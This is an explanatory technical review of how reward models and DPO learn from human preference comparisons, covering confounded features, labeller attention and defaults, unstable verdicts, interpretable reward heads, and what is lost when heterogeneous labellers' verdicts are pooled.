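Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found that DPO can change an internal signal that does not appear in the comparisons. They looked for a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed at its task. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of expected success, not in a moral sense. They built the direction from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. The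 direction is the average difference between activations just after and just before the player satisfies the rule. Pushing the activations along it made the model more confident on mathematics problems and less likely to reconsider its approach.

They then trained 50 versions of the model with DPO, each to pick one word, such as "accordion", from a short list. The versions chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. Before training, the preferred word had the highest value signal of all the options in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, this rose to 36.2%, and 44 of the 50 versions showed an increase. The signal also rose when the word appeared in an ordinary sentence written as the model's own text, about 25 times as much as it did for other words. It hardly changed when the word appeared in the user's message, which suggests that the signal reflects confidence in what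 the model is doing rather than a liking for the word.

The effect spread to unrelated programming tasks. When Jiang and colleagues asked the trained models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they do when someone pushes their activations towards high value. Using other words did not have this effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. A model that picked "accordion" just as often without becoming more confident would have fitted the comparisons equally well. The study covers one model and very simple preferences, and the signal ranked the preferred word highest far less often than the models chose it.

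The three sets of measurements do not contradict each other. Raina and colleagues measured final-layer shifts after training towards one broad goal, for which a shared direction is plausible. Jafari and colleagues trained for many goals at once, so the shift had to depend on the goal. Jiang and colleagues measured a single direction in a middle layer, at the preferred word. A shared direction whose strength varies with the text could explain their result, but a fixed vector added everywhere could not, because it would have raised the signal about equally for all words.

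The two studies conflict over what a small shift in activations implies. Raina and colleagues take the shift along a single direction as a sign that DPO changes little besides behaviour. In Jiang and colleagues' models, a preference for one word also changed how confidently the model wrote code, so even a simple change in activations can affect behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover.

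## Can comparisons show why an answer was preferred?

A comparison records which answer a labeller preferred, but not why. In the medical example, the labeller may have chosen the cautious answer for its accuracy or for its professional tone. A reward model trained on that comparison gives some weight to each feature, and those weights matter when it scores an answer that is well written but false.

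### Two features that always differ together

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features, accuracy and confidence of tone. In every training pair, the preferred answer is one point higher on both. The score gap is then the sum of the two weights, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data equally well. They make different predictions about a new pair, in which one answer is true but hesitant and the other is a confident falsehood:

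| Weights for accuracy, confidence | Preferred answer wins a training pair | Hesitant truth beats confident falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 73% | 27% |

With frozen features, the loss fixes the output weights only in the span of the training differences, so more pairs of the same kind would only confirm that the weights add up to 1. Pairs of equally accurate answers in which one sounds a point more confident would distinguish the three models, because they give the more confident answer a 50%, 62% and 73% chance of winning.

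In real data the correlation is rarely perfect, but informative pairs can still be scarce. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, calculate how scarce when the differences in two features follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The share of pairs in which each answer is better on one feature is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

If answers are scored by a weighted sum of two features, with positive weights, the choice of weights can change which answer ranks first only when each answer is better on one feature. For jointly normal features, this happens in 50% of pairs if the features are unrelated and 14% if their correlation is 0.9. In all other pairs, one answer is better on both features, so any positive weights rank it first.

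### A causal account

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the problem as one of cause and effect. In a drug trial, each patient would have one outcome with the drug and another without it, and doctors observe only one of the two. Likewise, a labeller would give some verdict on every possible prompt and pair of answers, but developers see the verdicts on only a few. Predicting the others requires assumptions:

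| Assumption | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded verdict is the one the labeller would give on that comparison | The labeller clicks the wrong button |
| No confounding | Which texts a labeller sees is unrelated to what that labeller prefers | Doctors ask technical questions and also prefer technical answers |
| Sufficient features | Labellers' scores depend on a text only through a certain set of features | The set leaves out length, which labellers care about |
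| Coverage of features | Every combination of these features can occur in a comparison | Accurate answers always sound confident |

If all four assumptions hold, the average verdict on a new comparison equals the average verdict on past comparisons with the same features. Developers then don't need to have seen the new texts or similarly worded ones. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several settings may make up for gaps in coverage.

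The features must include some that describe the prompt, because the prompt can change how much an answer's features matter, even though any amount it adds equally to both scores cancels out. For example, the best length for a summary is usually shorter than the best length for a story. If a reward model's training comparisons favor shorter answers but include only summaries, they provide no evidence about the best length for a story.

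Developers don't know in advance which features matter, so the network has to learn them from the data. It may then learn a feature, such as formatting, that merely accompanies what labellers care about.

### When the correlation breaks

To measure the effect of correlated features, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on several qualities. They defined an artificial reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and labelled pairs by which answer had the higher reward. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two features, and trained reward models on only the texts and labels. They tested the models on one set with the same correlation as the training data, and on another containing only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions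 better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy is lower on the opposed pairs even when the training features are uncorrelated, probably because an advantage on one feature partly offsets a disadvantage on the other and leaves a smaller difference in reward. The correlation itself accounts for the further drop from 64.5% to 57.8%. The effect would be hard to detect on ordinary test data, where accuracy fell by less than two points. The two features have a correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, close to the value in the third row.

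Unlimited data would determine the weights in all four cases, because no correlation is perfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification. More data would not help in the example of accuracy and confidence.

### The labeller's own aims

A correlation can also come from the people who give the verdicts. In many systems, users write the prompts and then judge the answers, so the same aims influence both. Similarly, labellers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset judged answers to one set of prompts by how helpful they were, and answers to a second set, meant to provoke harmful answers, by how harmless they were. The data contain no verdicts on how helpful the answers to the second set were.

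Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset to which other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations. They varied how often the labeller's aim matched the type of prompt, and told the reward models the aim behind each verdict. The simplest model received this aim as an additional input. A second design computed one shared representation and had a separate output for each aim. A third also penalised the shared representation if another network could guess the aim from it. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons in which aim and prompt type did not match:

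| Matching pairs in training | Aim as input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The penalty helps as long as some training pairs break the link between aim and prompt. When none do, all three designs fail on the missing combinations, and the one with the penalty does slightly worse than the others. But that design scored 68.4% on matching comparisons, the highest of the three, so someone who tested only on matching data would have chosen it. The problem is harder in real systems because the labeller's aim is usually unknown.

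### Collecting comparisons that separate the reasons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better architectures cannot replace better data. They recommend generating pairs of answers that differ in one chosen feature, such as tone, and assigning prompts to labellers at random. Blair and colleagues apply a similar idea to embeddings, using hard triplets that separate stance from wording.

An analyst can use pairs of answers that differ in only one feature to estimate how often people choose the answer with that feature. The estimate still depends on the mix of answers tested. If a confident tone makes true answers more attractive and false ones more annoying, its average effect depends on the proportion of true answers in the test, which the analyst has to choose.

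It is also hard to change only one feature of a text. A model asked to make an answer more confident may delete a caveat and make it less accurate. The two answers then differ in both confidence and accuracy, so someone has to check the rewritten answers before trusting the result.

Developers can also ask labellers for their reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* contains preferences and written justifications for answers that already had separate ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest using such explanations as a weak training signal for finding the relevant features. Writing a short explanation takes less work than rating every possible feature, but the explanation may leave out an influence that the labeller did not notice, such as the order of the answers.

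### Reward, attention and defaults

A labeller can care about accuracy and still choose a false answer after missing the error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models this by writing the log-odds of a verdict as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the labeller would find after careful study, and $\beta \ge 0$ is how much attention the labeller gives to this difference. The default $\eta$ covers influences such as a habit of choosing the first answer or a familiar format. All three can vary from pair to pair.

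Suppose 73% of labellers prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, so that $\ell = 1$. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | $\Delta$, falsehood minus truth | $\beta$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers value confidence more than accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| They value accuracy, but few notice the error and the tone attracts them | −2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Both answers are equally good to them, and the tone decides | 0 | any | 1 |

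The paper proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, the defaults $\eta = \ell - \beta\Delta$ reproduce the choice data exactly. More labels give a more precise estimate of $\ell$, but they do not separate it into defaults, attention and rewards. A larger network or a different training method doesn't help either, because all these combinations predict the same labels.

If defaults are ruled out ($\eta = 0$), any majority must favour the answer with the higher reward, but the size of the majority does not determine the reward gap. A gap of 1 with $\beta = 1$ gives the same log-odds as a gap of 10 with $\beta = 0.1$. An even split is compatible with any gap, because attention may be zero. Bradley-Terry training on an even split would treat the two answers as equally good, even if one contains a dangerous error that nobody noticed.

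Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most labellers prefer the better answer in every pair. In one of the paper's examples, the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Labellers easily see the difference between B and C but have trouble seeing how A differs from either, so 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. B scores higher than A because its large majority over C outweighs A's two small majorities.

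Low attention also makes labels less informative. Suppose there are no defaults, attention is known, and we want to identify the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error. If their rewards differ by 1, we need at least 4 labels when $\beta = 1$ and more than 320 when $\beta = 0.1$, because the number grows with $1/\beta^2$.

### What else could be observed

Data on how a labeller reached a choice, such as response time, can provide information that more choices cannot. The paper analyses an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference is known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was, while response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took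 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

The same data show signs of varying attention and of defaults. A given difference affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others', although eyesight and effort could also explain this. When participants looked at one bar for a second longer than at the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same increase as for one full step in quality. But people may look longer at what they are already about to choose, so the direction of cause and effect is unclear.

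Judging angles is much simpler than judging between two essays. Response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues used them to train reward models on real preference data. A labeller who never notices a false statement may also decide quickly, and the short response time would then wrongly suggest a clear preference.

Experiments on the labelling process are more direct. If a default comes only from the order of the answers, swapping them reverses its sign, so averaging the log-odds from both orders removes it. To find out whether people overlook an error, developers can point it out to a random half of the labellers. If 73% of the uninformed half prefer the false answer and only 20% of the informed half do, the original majority did not reflect a considered preference for confidence. The hint could push labellers towards the true answer, so it should state a fact they can verify,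 without recommending an answer.

### Verdicts without a stable reason

Asking why a labeller preferred an answer assumes that they had a reason and would judge similarly tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether human feedback reflects genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion from whatever the wording brought to mind.

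People sometimes rate similar items inconsistently. In PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people rated prompts or answers on 100-point scales, pairs of similar items rated by the same person were counted as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a very similar request.

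These figures may overstate how unreliable comparisons are, because someone who uses the scale differently from day to day could still choose consistently between two answers seen side by side. Some of the items also differed in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts to be equivalent, and 17% of the ratings on those three differed by more than 30 points. They also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference. They had selected the 44 for being inconsistent, so this result can't show how common such cases are.

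Removing the less consistent people changed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a bias that averaging over many people would not remove. The scale may contribute to the difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency could therefore select people with extreme views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

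Repeating some comparisons with the order or wording changed would take little extra work and would reveal unstable verdicts, but it would not show whether labellers interpret the question differently from one another. One labeller may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean supportive, and both would give consistent verdicts.

### Which features do reward models reward?

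Even if the data leave the reason open, a trained reward model gives definite scores, and researchers can study which features raise them. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One had learned from general data on tasks such as summarising, and the other had also learned from the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. Revel and colleagues then fitted

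$$r = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k t_k + \varepsilon,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 if the answer has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each pair and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. They call the coefficient $\beta_k$ the feature's imprint (it is unrelated to the attention $\beta$ above). It estimates how much higher an answer scores with the feature than without it when the other marked features are the same.

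The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the reward model trained without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the one trained with it. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. The first model agreed with 57% of the human verdicts and the second with 74%, so the second still disagreed with 26% of the verdicts it was trained on. Some of the verdicts may be mistakes, because GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time when both reward models disagreed with the human, compared with 86% when both agreed.

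An imprint is an association, so correlated features cause the same problem here as in training. The reward model with weights of 0 for accuracy and 1 for confidence does not reward accuracy itself. But if accurate answers always sound confident and the analyst marks only accuracy, the regression gives accuracy an imprint of 1. Revel and colleagues followed standard practice and removed features that could be predicted too well from the others. This makes the estimates more stable, but the effect of a removed feature can then appear in the imprints of the remaining features.

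Changing the texts is a stronger test. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The change in tone had a small effect on the reward model, lowering its agreement with the human verdicts from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive a text sounded had a clear effect. The odds that a correct ranking turned into a wrong one rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

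### Heads with names

ArmoRM, one of the two reward models Nadaf examined, has 19 outputs, which engineers call heads, with names such as "honesty" and "is safe". The names come from what raters were asked, so they aren't evidence that the model discovered from comparisons why people prefer some answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took the network of a reward model trained on comparisons, froze it, and fitted each head to separate ratings of single answers, some given by people and others by GPT-4.

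Of the parts that Wang and colleagues added to the frozen network, only the small gating network that combines the heads was trained on comparisons. It uses the prompt to give each head a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. It was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss while everything else stayed fixed. Its weights can therefore be ambiguous in the same way as the weights for accuracy and confidence. If answers that score higher for truthfulness also score higher by the same amount for following instructions, moving weight from one head to the other doesn't change any prediction.

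In an example from Wang and colleagues' online documentation for ArmoRM, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The head with the largest coefficient is "code complexity", at 0.20, followed by "verbosity" at −0.11 and "instruction following" at 0.08. The request has nothing to do with code, so that head's name doesn't explain the score. Perhaps the head also tracks some quality that matters for word lists.

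Most of the heads also correlate strongly with verbosity. Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity head from each of the others. They choose each multiple so that the correlation on UltraFeedback becomes zero. The correction removes the influence of length even where it was justified, such as when a longer answer was more helpful because it covered more. The correlation may also return on other data.

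The combined score reached 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model of the same size that supplied the frozen network. This result supports the score as a whole, but it does not show that each head measures what its name suggests.

Ordinary preference data are also a poor test of a single head. If people prefer the shorter answer in 60% of pairs, a head that measures verbosity perfectly will score the preferred answer higher in only 40% of them. A head named "safety" could do well on these data by measuring general quality instead of safety. An auditor needs pairs that differ in the named attribute and little else, and should check that the matching head ranks them better than the other 18 do.

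## What is lost when many people's comparisons are pooled?

Preference datasets usually combine verdicts from many labellers, and the standard losses don't depend on who gave each verdict. The trained reward model assigns one score to each answer, even if the labellers want different things.

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B with a reward gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer B with a gap of 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers in the majority choose A 73% of the time and those in the minority choose it 2% of the time. Altogether A wins a share of

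$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517,$$

so training scores A about 0.07 above B. But the average gap is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$, which favours B.

Stronger feelings in the minority would hardly change the results. If the minority's gap were 40 instead of 4, the average gap would be −11.3, but A would still win 51.2% of the comparisons, because minority labellers can only choose B every time, however strongly they prefer it.

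### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that influences a verdict but is not an input to the reward model. In the example, it is the group a labeller belongs to, but it could also be the instructions the labeller received or a lapse of attention. They prove that if all pairs of answers are equally common in the data, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, here the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others.

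At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which requires

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} p(y, y'),$$

where $p(y,y')$ is the pooled share of verdicts for $y$ over $y'$. The right side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count gets a higher score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO's implied rewards follow the same order.

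In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant learns not to mention the grants, which slightly improves the answers for the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

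Pooling does less harm when disagreement resembles ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks answers by average reward if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. The difference in reward between two answers then varies symmetrically across people, so the majority prefers the answer with the higher average reward. In the two-group example the distribution is lopsided, with 70% of labellers 1.5 above the average difference and 30% 3.5 below it.

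They also measured the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether a labeller was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Scores | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
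| Harmlessness | Single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Distribution, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use their own method, which gives each answer a distribution of scores. Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their distributions penalises those that one aim favours and the other rejects. This roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with using single scores, although the model wasn't given each labeller's aim.

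A distribution of scores for each answer can show that people disagree without recovering their average score. In one version of the method, each answer's scores follow a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. An answer then wins most comparisons with another exactly when its mean is higher, so this version would still put A's mean above B's in the two-group example.

### The same verdicts from different populations

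Even unlimited anonymous verdicts on A and B could not distinguish these two populations:

| Population | Verdicts for A | Average gap | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.069 | 51.7% | 0.069 | 0 |
| 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 4 | 51.7% | −0.5 | 5.25 |

They differ both in which answer has the higher average reward and in how much people disagree.

Shirali and colleagues take the average reward as the goal for a single policy that has to serve everyone. Part of their argument is that adding a constant to all of one group's rewards does not change that group's preferences between answers or the ranking of answers by average reward. But it can change which answer has the highest minimum reward across groups, just as it can across several reward models, so the comparisons don't determine which answer a rule that protects the worst-off group in this way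 would pick. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem, and they weight each person equally.

The proof that anonymous data cannot identify the ranking by average reward holds for any number of answers. It takes an arbitrary population, multiplies every reward by 100, and adds 99 indifferent people for each original member. For example, if everyone originally prefers A to B by 1, A wins 73% of the comparisons. After the change, 1% of people prefer A by 100 and the rest are indifferent, so the average reward gap is still 1, but A wins only 50.5% of the comparisons.

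With a factor of 1,000, A wins 50.05% of comparisons. In a mirror-image population that prefers B, A wins 49.95%, so telling the two populations apart takes millions of verdicts on this pair alone. The number of verdicts needed grows without limit as the factor increases, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every population with the same average rewards.

Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for the variance of the gap. It applies to M-estimators, methods that choose an estimate by minimising an average loss over the data, as most training does. When verdicts are anonymous, the expected loss depends on the population only through the pooled shares, so such a method would give the same estimate for both populations in the table.

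### Recovering two groups from anonymous verdicts

Comparisons among several answers can reveal more about the groups than comparisons of a single pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, study populations of exactly two groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. They prove that with at least five answers, the pooled shares for all pairs almost always determine both groups' scores and relative sizes.

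Counting equations and unknowns makes the number five plausible. Five answers form ten pairs, and each pair's share gives one equation. Each of the two groups has four free scores once we fix its offset, and the relative size of the groups is one more unknown, for a total of nine. Four answers would give only six equations for seven unknowns. Ten equations in nine unknowns can still have several solutions, so the count is not a proof. Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to show that this happens only in special cases that together have measure zero. In one such case, the two groups have identical scores, so their relative size does not affect the verdicts.

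So if the two groups also compared three other answers, unlimited data would almost always show that B has the higher average reward. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which rules out a single amount of data that suffices for all populations with the same average. The theorem on mixtures sets no limit on the amount of data and assumes exactly two groups.

This method requires accurate shares for all ten pairs among the same five answers. Typical preference datasets, with one comparison per answer, are far from providing them. Nobody knows the number of groups in advance either.

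### Labels that show who disagrees

A second verdict from the same person adds information that anonymous verdicts lack. Suppose every labeller compares A and B twice, judging afresh each time. If everyone prefers A by 0.069, 27% choose A both times. In the two-group population, 37% do, because the people who chose A the first time mostly belong to the group that prefers it.

Shirali and colleagues need only a dataset in which each verdict comes with another by the same person, possibly on a different comparison. They train a model to predict such pairs of verdicts and use it to estimate the variance $V$ of the gap between two answers. With $\bar\Delta$ as the average gap, the pooled share is approximately

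$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V,$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. In the two-group example the first term alone gives 38%, and both together give 52.9%, close to the true 51.7%.

The correction is crude when people disagree this much. With $V = 5.25$, the formula gives between 50% and 53% for every average gap from −1 to 0, so it is hard to tell from the pooled share where in that range the average lies. Their variance estimate is also approximate, and would be 1.9 instead of 5.25 in this example. This may help explain why, in their simulations with three groups, corrections stronger than the theory recommends brought the policy closer to the best one.

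If every group judges every comparison, an exact method exists. It keeps only the comparisons on which all groups agree. With $n$ equally large groups whose gaps are $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n,$$

and dividing by $n$ gives the average gap. We can treat the two-group population as ten equal groups, seven with a gap of 1 and three with a gap of −4. The sum is −5, which gives the correct average of −0.5. But all ten groups would agree on only about one comparison in 10,000.

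Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups of labellers, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right policy has to ignore the comparisons on which groups disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the scores and relabelling the data with the averages. This method uses all the comparisons, but it takes more training and storage, and developers need to know each labeller's group.

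They tested the exact method on HH-RLHF, relabelled by three artificial groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. For reward models, agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% with ordinary training on pooled labels to 93.9% with the exact method. For DPO, it rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. For each comparison, they drew new labels until all three groups agreed, so the experiment did not include the effect of discarding data.

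Labellers could also provide more than a choice between two answers. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, training a model to predict numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average rating. But people use rating scales differently. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one person rates three films 1, 4 and 7, and another rates them 7, 8 and 9. Complete rankings avoid this problem, and four answers are then enough to identify two groups in almost all cases. The same is true when labellers pick the best of three answers.

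### Cycles that no score can fit

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeats the classic example, in which one third of a population ranks three answers A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

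Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how a reward model's representation affects this problem. They use the same cycle and describe each answer by two yes-or-no features. Suppose the features are whether an answer contains an example and whether it contains a warning. A has only an example, B only a warning, and C both. A network that represents only the first feature has to give A and C the same score, so it predicts an even split between them, though two thirds of people prefer C. A network that represents both features can score all three answers differently, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle.

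Dong and colleagues split the average mismatch $D$ between the true shares $p$ and the predicted ones $q$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,q)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p_\phi\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the average of $p$ over all the pairs that the network cannot distinguish. With one feature, $p_\phi$ is 50% for every pair in the example. The embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison of different answers, and the best scores have no agreement cost. With both features, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057. The total is the same in both cases, but the cycle appears in $p_\phi$ only with both features.

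Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for the two parts that move in opposite directions as the representation becomes finer. They conclude that a representation of intermediate detail can be best. The decomposition does not support this conclusion for the loss on a given set of comparisons, because a network that represents both features can ignore one of them, so its lowest possible loss is never higher than the coarser network's.

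Their experiments used artificial preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. For the real data, they represented the items with general-purpose sentence encoders instead of trained reward models. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Perfectly fitted scores could not produce such a minimum if each representation keeps all the distinctions of the smaller ones, so the minimum probably comes from how they obtained the scores. In the DPO experiments, for example, they kept the policy fixed and only averaged its implied rewards.

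The decomposition shows that a larger network cannot remove the agreement cost, and more training doesn't necessarily help. In a simulation on artificial data, Dong and colleagues alternated between fitting the scores and shifting the data towards high-scoring answers, and the total mismatch rose over ten rounds.

### Do reward models recognise contested pairs?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets with several labellers per comparison. Labellers disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Among the contested pairs they classified, the length of the answers played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects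 taste rather than the random noise that standard training assumes.

They then tested whether reward models from 2024 could identify contested pairs. For models that give each answer a single score, a small margin between the two scores counted as a sign of disagreement. For the other models, the predicted spread of opinions could also be used. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair people agreed on, where guessing would give 50%.

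| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 49.4% | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 40.0% | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, all verdicts | 43.8% | 48.9% |
| Mean and variance for each answer | 61.5% | 58.2% |
| Distribution of ratings for each answer | – | 64.8% |

The single-score models' margins were no smaller on contested pairs than on agreed ones. Training on all verdicts should reduce the margins on contested pairs in the training data, so the loss alone does not explain this. Apparently the models could not predict from a new pair's text that people would disagree about it. Even a perfectly fitted margin would be ambiguous, because a margin near zero can mean either that people disagree strongly or that nobody cares.

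On MultiPref, a language model acting as a judge picked a winner about as often when labellers disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When labellers disagreed and one answer complied with a request while the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who uses such a model as the only labeller may therefore get a dataset with no sign that people disagree.

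### When a pooled ranking is the goal

The average reward is not always the right target. In the two-group example, B has the higher average only because the minority's gap of 4 counts four times as much as the majority's gap of 1. The Bradley-Terry model infers these gaps from how consistently people choose, so averaging them would give careful labellers more influence than careless ones with the same values. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda count limits each person's influence, which may be what a developer wants when choosing one default answer for a varied public.

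It can also find a compromise that majority voting misses. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Answer | Wins against the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.2 |

In one example, a majority of labellers prefers answer A to each of the others, but Bradley-Terry training ranks answer B first. B seems the better default because every labeller ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last.

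The compromise depends on which answers are in the data. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would beat B. Shirali and colleagues studied this sensitivity on 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using rewards estimated from people's answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

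Labellers can also manipulate a Borda count. If A's supporters in the example pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers who understand the system have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Developers who want the majority's choice can replace the individual verdicts on each pair with a single majority verdict before training. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if every pair is compared, the reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat. An answer that beats every other answer by majority therefore always ranks first. However, a 52% majority counts as much as a unanimous verdict.

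Xiao and colleagues note that ordinary training gives the same kind of ranking when each pair has exactly one label, and suggest that this helps explain why such training works well in practice. But the ranking then reflects the verdict of whoever happened to label each pair. In the two-group example, a single verdict favours B 48% of the time, although 70% of labellers prefer A.

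## What settles the values that comparisons leave open?

Many reward models can fit the same comparisons. Which one a training run returns depends on the starting weights, the architecture, the training algorithm and chance.

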